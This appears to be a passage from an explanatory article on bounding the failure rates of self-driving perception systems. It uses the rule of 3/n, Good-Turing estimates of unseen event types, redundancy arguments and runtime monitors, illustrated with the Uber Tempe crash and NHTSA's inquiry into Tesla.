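After 300 signs without a miss, the 95% confidence upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. This means that if the true rate were higher, a run of 300 signs without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, since that would also depend on how plausible different rates were before the test. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

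The rule's bound accounts for unknown conditions without requiring a list of them. Suppose headlight reflections wash out one sign in 50 and the detector misses all of those. A random sample of 300 signs will almost certainly include some of these misses, even if nobody has thought of reflection. If reflections affect only one sign in 10,000, the sample will probably include no such misses, but they add just 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

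A group may be at high risk even when the overall bound on the miss rate is low. Suppose a detector finds all 20,000 pedestrians in a test, 20 of whom use wheelchairs. The bound is 0.015% for pedestrians overall but about 14% for wheelchair users.

Deaths are so rare that the same rule demands enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a fatality to match human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

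n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Uber's driving record before the Tempe crash was too short to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. According to NTSB, the cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, used the same software and ended without a death, the upper bound would be one fatal crash per 16,700 trips, or one per 187,000 miles. Human drivers average one death per 92 million miles, so Uber's record was compatible with a rate almost 500 times as high.

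Large fleets have since made distance less of an obstacle. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla says its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace, they cover 275 million miles in about 32 hours. But people drive many of those miles themselves and supervise the rest, so a mile without a crash may mean only that the driver was paying attention.

### When the assumptions fail

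The calculation assumes independent tests, but consecutive video frames are not independent. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, which would give a bound of about 0.008%. If those frames show only 12 different stop signs, the engineers have at most 12 independent tests, and the bound is 22%. If all 12 signs are on the same foggy road, they share a triggering condition and may amount to little more than one test.

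The test conditions also have to match later driving. Suppose a team establishes a bound of 0.1% in summer, and a new type of electric scooter then comes to make up 2% of the road users that the detector meets. In the worst case, the detector misses every scooter, so the bound on the overall miss rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

Almost all of that comes from the scooters, and no amount of older data will reduce it. The team needs data that include them.

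New software causes a similar problem. After retraining, a clean record describes only the old network, and the new one may fail where the old one succeeded. Engineers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but they need to support that argument, because retraining can change the response to any image. The rule also doesn't apply if they fix each failure and repeat the same test until it produces none, because they have then fitted the network to the test, which is no longer a random sample.

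### Types of event seen only once

The rule of 3/n bounds how often a detector fails. A team that keeps a log of unusual events may also want to know how likely the next one is to be of a type not yet in the log. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised an estimate for this kind of question, which Good published in 1953:

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of recorded events, and N₁ is the number of event types that occur exactly once. If 40 of 1,000 events are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 4%.

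This works because the next event on the road should have about the same chance of being new as an event picked at random from the log has of being new relative to the rest, provided that the next event comes from the same distribution. A logged event is new in this sense if its type does not occur among the other 999. That is true of 40 events, so the chance is 4%.

The same result follows from the probabilities. If type j has probability pⱼ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n events is Σ n pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that an event's type does not appear among n − 1 others. In a long log, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters.

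The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 15 such types, the error is √70 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.8 percentage points, so a reasonable range around the 4% estimate is 2.4% to 5.6%.

The estimate does not show how many types are unseen or how many of those are dangerous. By the rule of 3/n, a type absent from 1,000 events probably has a frequency below 0.3%. A total frequency of 4% therefore suggests at least a dozen or so unseen types, but there could be thousands of much rarer ones.

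Uber's incident list makes a small worked example. Before the Tempe crash, NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents with test cars in autonomous mode:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| A passing pedestrian vandalised the test car | 2 |
| The test car hit a bent bollard | 1 |
| The test car hit a parked car after the operator swerved | 1 |

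Two types occur once, so the estimated chance that the next event is of a new type is 2 ÷ 37, or about 5%. The fatal collision with a pedestrian that followed was of a new type. But an analyst could just as reasonably group the bollard and the parked car as "test car hit a stationary object", in which case no type would occur only once and the estimate would fall to zero.

This dependence on categories is the method's main weakness for triggering conditions. A log that separates drizzle from sleet will have more types seen once than a log that only has "rain". More seriously, the estimate includes only new types that someone recognises as new. If an engineer files a stop sign washed out by headlights under "missed sign at night", it counts as a known type, and the estimated share of unknown types falls when it should rise. If the detector misses a sign and nobody notices, the log has no entry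 for it.

The estimate also assumes that events are independent and come from a stable distribution. Adee and colleagues recorded almost entirely on motorways, so an estimate based on their data would be of little use for cities. A team that opens a service in a new city, or replaces its detector, should start a new log or at least check whether new types suddenly appear more often.

### Estimating a network's residual error

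Peleska and colleagues compute classes from a network that detects obstacles for driverless freight trains, then use them to estimate the network's residual error. If the estimate is too high, further training can reduce the error probability to an acceptable level.

For the whole train, Peleska and colleagues set a target of fewer than one hazardous failure per 10 million hours. Demonstrating that directly would take about 30 million hours of operation without a hazard, or more than 3,400 years. Redundancy makes the task manageable, because the train accepts a result only if three subsystems, each with two channels, agree, and otherwise switches to a safe state. They calculate that such a design can meet the target with cameras alone at speeds up to 120 km/h.

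This result depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. Suppose each of three subsystems misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. Now suppose one obstacle in 100,000 appears in fog so dense that every camera misses it. All three subsystems then fail together about once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often. A test on 3,000 obstacles, enough to support a bound of one miss in 1,000 for each subsystem, has only a 3% chance of including such a case.

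Different types of sensor help with fog, and the team recommends adding them to reduce the hazard rate further. They do not make failures independent in general, because a condition nobody has considered may affect several sensors or the software that combines them. The result may also not apply to cars, which cannot always stop safely when their sensors disagree. The team restricted it to slower trains because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

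### Recognising unfamiliar inputs while driving

A residual error estimate applies to driving as a whole, so it can't warn of an error on the next frame. Runtime monitors are meant to do this. Some compare the network's internal response to each image with its responses to the training images, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. In principle, they can flag a condition that nobody has identified.

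The threshold is hard to set because unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of those along with 1% of ordinary frames. In a million frames it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove many of these, but at 72 km/h the car travels 20 metres during each second of delay.

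NHTSA's findings on Tesla's software for detecting impaired visibility give recent evidence of how well a runtime monitor works on the road in a very large fleet. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The nine are a selection of failures, so they do not show how often the monitor works.

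Tesla's monitor also appears to depend on named conditions, because NHTSA's letter requests examples of each condition or scene tag in the training data that triggers it. Such a monitor can detect fog in a new place, but there is little reason to expect it to detect something outside its categories. It also faces a trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. In the letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more missed detections. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed the chime.

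A correct alarm is useful only if the car responds to it sensibly. In Tempe, the software classed the woman as "other", meaning an unknown object, 5.2 seconds before impact and several times after that. It had in effect detected something unfamiliar, but its rules treated unknown objects as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. A more cautious rule, such as slowing down for any unknown object near the road, could have used the same output to gain time, but it would also cause more unnecessary braking.

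An unfamiliar input is also different from a wrong output. A detector may handle a new type of lorry well but miss an ordinary pedestrian in a scene that resembles thousands of training images. The monitor could also fail to distinguish a stop sign that headlights have turned into a pale octagon from any other pale panel at the roadside.

### From an estimate to a named condition

A team can know that 4% of future events will probably be of new types without knowing what those types are. The figure is useful for deciding whether to release a system, how closely to monitor it and how cautiously it should drive, but a film crew can't use it to decide what to look for. To work that out, someone has to examine particular cases and recognise what they have in common, as Kurzidem and colleagues did when they looked at the frames behind one line in a plot and found fog in them.

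Engineers who identify one missing condition learn little about how many others are missing. Uber could add pedestrians with bicycles to its specification and still have no better idea of how many other combinations its software would misclassify. To find out, it would need to test the revised software in new, randomly sampled driving and log what went wrong.

A runtime monitor can connect the two tasks if the manufacturer saves the flagged frames, including those from trips that ended safely. Engineers can sort them, name new conditions, and track whether the share of conditions seen only once falls. They should also label a random sample of unflagged frames, because the monitor may miss the same conditions as the detector. The work depends on consistent labels, which Tesla told the regulator it had lacked even for crashes.
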